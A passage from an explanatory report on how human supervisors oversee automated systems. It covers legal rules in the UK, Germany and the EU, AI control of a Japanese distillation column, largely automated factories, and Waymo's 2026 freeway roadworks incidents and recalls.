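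For a vehicle with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey, which is closer to the second view. The Act makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates people hurt by a car that was driving itself, so victims don't have to prove a software fault first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was liable, such as the manufacturer. The government planned to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026, before the rest of the system takes effect.

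German law comes closest to giving the vehicle and its supervisor a veto over each other. If a driverless vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry, it must stop in a safe state and propose possible manoeuvres to its technical supervisor. The supervisor assesses them and may approve one. The vehicle must still check any manoeuvre the supervisor gives it, and must not carry out one that would endanger people. The supervisor can switch off the automated driving at any time.

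This arrangement follows the second view, with unusually clear steps. It might not have prevented the Austin mistake, because a car that wrongly registers a bus's signals as off won't detect that it is about to break a rule. The keeper has to store data on events such as the supervisor's interventions and any collisions or near misses, and give it to the federal motor transport authority on request. The keeper is liable for injuries even when not at fault, up to €10 million per accident. A negligent supervisor can be liable too, but the keeper must have insurance that covers the supervisor.

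Article 14 of the EU AI Act matters more for control rooms than for driverless cars, which are largely left to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. This is because the Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Designers must make it possible for people to understand such a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state. They must also help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much.

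This mainly reflects the first view. The Act requires employers to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but no law can guarantee that they will notice a fault in time. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A similar rule for stopped school buses would have required a second opinion in Austin.

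Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states agreed to delay it until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in traffic control, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act requires the companies that supply high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but it has no rules on who must compensate victims. A separate EU directive on defective products makes manufacturers liable for faulty software even without proof of negligence. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

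The EU Machinery Regulation covers machines such as driverless factory trucks and farm vehicles. Some autonomous mobile machines need a supervisory function, which lets a person receive information and alerts from a distance. The person may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. They may start or move it only if they can see its surroundings, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not run if the supervisory function is not active.

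The regulation adopts the second view but allows machines to operate only while a supervisor is available. A warehouse that loses its link to the supervisor has to stop its trucks, whereas a Waymo car may drive on until it finds somewhere to pull over. The stricter rule makes sense in a warehouse because a stopped truck there may block an aisle but won't hold up a fire engine. If a machine turns out to be dangerous, the manufacturer has to correct it and inform the authorities.

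None of the five adopts the third view. They require people to be able to intervene, but none requires them to keep doing some of the everyday control work so that they stay good at it.

### When a right to override makes a system safer

A supervisor's overrides can do more good than harm even if most of them are wrong, as long as the mistakes they prevent are much more harmful than the ones they cause. Suppose that in 100 cases the supervisor wants to stop and the machine doesn't, and the supervisor is right in 30. If a needless stop does one unit of harm and a failure to stop when necessary does five, the overrides prevent 150 units of harm and cause 70. Now suppose that in 100 cases the supervisor wants to move and the machine wants to wait, and the supervisor is again right in 30. If a needless wait does one unit of harm and a wrong move does five, the overrides prevent 30 units and cause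 350.

This is a good reason to make it easy to stop a machine and hard to force it to move, as German law and the Machinery Regulation do. This reason is weaker where waiting is dangerous, such as on railway tracks or in front of an ambulance.

Companies could measure the effect of overrides by replaying each one in a simulator to see what the machine would have done on its own. They would also have to count the times when a supervisor should have intervened but didn't, and the times when the machine rejected good advice. A controlled experiment would give the same faults to two groups of trained supervisors, only one of which could overrule the machine. In some scenes, the machine should look wrong but be right, because otherwise the experiment would reward people for overriding everything.

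Under its new rules, California no longer requires companies that test automated vehicles to report when the driver takes over for safety reasons. Companies must still report takeovers that follow a system failure, but a driver who brakes because working software has misjudged a pedestrian may no longer appear in the public figures. Waymo treats its records of incidents involving remote advice as confidential. It could start by publishing how often its cars send questions about school buses to remote advisers, how often the answer is wrong, and how often the software rejects a wrong answer.

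## Whether better AI removes the need for supervisors

In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of a supervisor was a lift operator who reopened the doors for a late passenger. Few lifts have an operator now, but passengers can still reach a person through the alarm button, and mechanics still come when the doors jam. One call centre can cover thousands of lifts, so the number of supervisors per lift has fallen almost to zero. People who say that AI will make supervisors unnecessary sometimes mean a similar reduction, and sometimes mean that nobody will be needed at all, which is a claim that needs much stronger evidence.

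### The case that supervision is temporary

Supervisors do the tasks that engineers have not yet automated, and those tasks are becoming fewer. Most of Motional's remote sessions used to involve unusual stationary obstacles, for example, but few do now. Waymo's cars also crash less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to an independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

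AI could also do the supervising, and it would avoid several of the weaknesses that make people poor at watching reliable machines. Software doesn't get bored, and it can watch every camera on a motorway at once. Engineers can rehearse a rare fault with it thousands of times, so it would not lose the skill through lack of use. But an AI monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the system it monitors. If both learned from the same recordings, both may fail to recognise the same row of cones.

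### The case that people will stay

The opposing argument is that companies use better machines more widely, and wider use produces new situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they have no set response for as the company expands across 15 cities. Easy requests also disappear first, so supervisors are left with the hardest ones and are less prepared for them because their skills have decayed.

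In the earlier example, hourly one-minute requests from 3,000 cars kept 50 agents busy. Suppose better software cuts requests to one per car every five hours, and the company expands to 15,000 cars. It still gets 3,000 requests an hour. But if the remaining requests are harder and take three minutes each, they keep 150 agents busy. The company needs three times as many agents, even though it has one busy agent for every 100 cars instead of every 60.

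Companies may also need a minimum number of staff however good their software becomes. California requires them to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. A company therefore has to staff a phone line day and night even if its cars never request help.

### A distillation column in Japan

An AI program controlled a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant in Japan for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, according to Yokogawa (2022). Yokogawa, a control-systems company, developed the program with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The column separated two substances with similar boiling points. Conventional controllers could not cope with it, partly because rain or snow could suddenly change the temperature, so skilled operators had judged how far to open the valves and entered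 the settings themselves. The program took over this work. It had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible.

The program used reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and uses a score to learn which ones work. It learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data, not on the real column. The engineers then checked its decisions against past records and live readings, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. They connected it to the valves only after these checks. They kept the existing interlocks, which block unsafe actions, and planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. The operators monitored the column and essentially never had to intervene.

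The program controlled only one part of the chemical plant, although Yokogawa announced this as AI running the plant. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year in total. The plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, adopted the program permanently in March 2023, a month after Yokogawa started selling the technology as a service. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control and that operators no longer had to enter settings. The program kept working after engineers modified the plant, and while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C.

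This is good evidence that AI can reduce supervision, because the work had depended on experienced operators' judgment and conventional automation had failed at it. It is much weaker evidence about how the AI would handle rare faults. A fault that happens once a year on average has only a 9% chance of occurring in any 35 days, and one that happens once in ten years has only about a 10% chance of occurring in a full year. The interlocks and operators remain in place for such faults. Yokogawa defines this kind of AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". When ENEOS adopted the program, a Yokogawa vice president said that highly experienced operators still had to intervene in many areas.

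The result also lets us estimate how much of the steam saving would be lost under the third view. If operators ran the column by hand for one hour of every eight-hour shift, and steam use immediately returned to its old level for that hour, the saving would fall from 40% to 35%. That reduction may be worth accepting if operators are expected to return to manual control in a malfunction. Without this practice, the plant will eventually have to rely on people who have never controlled the column. ENEOS has reason to worry about this, since it named the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's main problems.

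### Factories without production workers

Factories described as running without people, often called "lights-out" or "dark" factories, usually still have some workers. When a New York Times reporter visited a Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands in 2012, 128 robot arms did the assembly, but several dozen people worked each shift, about a tenth as many as at a sister factory in China. Popular accounts of the Philips factory often mention only nine quality inspectors. In 2015, Chinese news reports called a phone-parts factory in Dongguan "unmanned" after it cut its workforce from 650 to 60. The remaining workers checked the lines and watched the control system, and the general manager hoped to cut their number to 20.

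Both factories therefore needed roughly a tenth of the usual workforce. These headcounts probably leave out the robot suppliers' service engineers and remote monitoring staff, so the actual reduction may be smaller.

FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, comes closer to having nobody on site. It has said that its robots can build other robots for up to 30 days without supervision. If each of 128 robots stops once every 500 hours, one of them stops about every four hours. For a 90% chance of getting through 30 days without a stop, each robot would have to average 100 years between stops. Such a factory therefore needs enough spare capacity to let a few robots stand idle until somebody comes to fix them. This applies the second view to a whole building, and it works because an idle robot rarely endangers anyone.

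### AI that advises operators

AI can also help the people who remain. In a study published in 2024, Samuel Kernan Freire and colleagues tried out a language-model assistant at a factory. It answered operators' questions using the factory's documents and knowledge that experienced colleagues had shared. Users thought it would help them find information and solve problems faster, but they preferred to learn from a human expert if one was available. These are opinions, so they don't show how much time the assistant saved or how often it was wrong.

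Average time saved can be misleading. Suppose an assistant saves five minutes on each of 95 faults out of 100 but misleads the operator for 20 minutes on each of the other five. It still saves almost four minutes per fault on average. But when the stirred vessel's cooling pump stopped, the crew had less than 13 minutes to act, so one 20-minute delay could lose the vessel. A trial should therefore report results for correct and wrong advice separately.

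Yokogawa also offers a version of its AI that only suggests target values to operators, and says that differences between skilled and less skilled operators will disappear. That is useful while the suggestions are good, but a manager could no longer tell from the plant's output which operators would cope without them.

Whether an operator should check the advice depends on how accurate it is. Suppose a program diagnoses 95% of faults correctly. Suppose also that the operator notices half of its mistakes, about the same rate as the students in the 2008 study by Manzey and colleagues, but rejects 3% of its correct answers, and that after rejecting an answer, the operator finds the right one 80% of the time.

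| Program's accuracy | Program's mistakes in 1,000 faults | Operator corrects | Operator adds | Mistakes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 6 | 36 |
| 98.5% | 15 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Once the program's accuracy exceeds about 98.5%, the operator's checks do more harm than good. This is probably the best argument for eventually removing the supervisor from a routine decision, even if the program is imperfect. But the table counts every mistake equally. If the operator catches dangerous leaks and the only mistakes he adds are needless inspections, the checks are still worthwhile at 99.5%. The operator might also be right less than 80% of the time on the faults the program gets wrong, since those are likely to be the difficult ones.

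### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's growth in 2026 tests whether wider use keeps producing new problems. The company began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. A year later it ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, with freeway trips in five (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It gave more than 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, a record (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

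Freeway roadworks caused repeated trouble:

| 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it dealt with closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and expanded remote assistance |
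| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered coned-off lanes | Later filed a recall |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the spring incidents, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) describes the autumn ones. Waymo said the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

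Engineers had obviously foreseen roadworks, but Waymo told NHTSA that its software had sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone or had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The June update was meant to correct both faults and to slow the car when it might be in a construction zone, but it evidently did not correct them well enough. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

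California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes a spokesperson who called the cars' repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety", because workers and equipment were present. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. It is still testing on freeways, but now needs a trained specialist at the wheel of every car, whereas in February it had one remote agent on duty for about every 43 cars.

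A car that does not recognise a closure will not request help with it, so having more agents waiting for requests would not have kept these cars out. Agents could help once a car was inside, and Waymo's June changes let them do more. Keeping the cars out requires better detection, or somebody to send the cars notice of each closure in advance.

Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses in 2025, and in May 2026 it recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might drive onto flooded roads, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). On 19 November it filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was over lanes closed for freeway roadworks, and the remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed them by hand. Cummings had already singled out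 traffic officers' gestures as a problem in 2014.

Waymo's safety record is still very good. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's calculation that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. The closed-lane incidents barely affect that figure, because crash rates do not count near misses or a car driving among road workers without hitting one. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software changes too often for past miles to prove much about the current version. He also objected to calling the cars autonomous, because so many people work behind the scenes.

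The incidents support the view that expansion creates work for people, at least for a while. They don't show that the software has stopped improving. There were 13 incidents in April and May and 11 in October and November, but Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove in each period, so the rate per mile could have risen or fallen.

### Which trends would support each case

| Trend | Supervision is temporary if | People will stay if |
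|---|---|---|
| Interventions | Requests and silent failures per mile keep falling, and each new city starts near the level of the old ones | Rates fall in old cities but start high again in each new city or type of road |
| Severity | Vehicles that get no answer nearly always end up somewhere harmless | Requests are rarer, but more of them are urgent or take a long time |
| Staffing | Total hours worked fall while the fleet grows | Hours per vehicle fall, but total hours level off or rise |

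The staffing figures should include hotline staff, roadside crews, maintenance technicians and contractors. Otherwise a company could appear to need fewer supervisors because it had moved their work to another department.

A falling request rate is enough to justify fewer supervisors per machine, but before removing them all, a company would need to know what happens when nobody answers. It could withhold answers to a random 1% of requests from cars on quiet streets, while an agent watched and stepped in if necessary. If 300,000 such requests ended without a bad outcome, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 would end badly. With 3,000 requests an hour across the fleet, this would take about 14 months. The result would apply only to the software, streets and kinds of request in the trial, so the company would have to repeat at least part of the trial before running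 cars on a new type of road.
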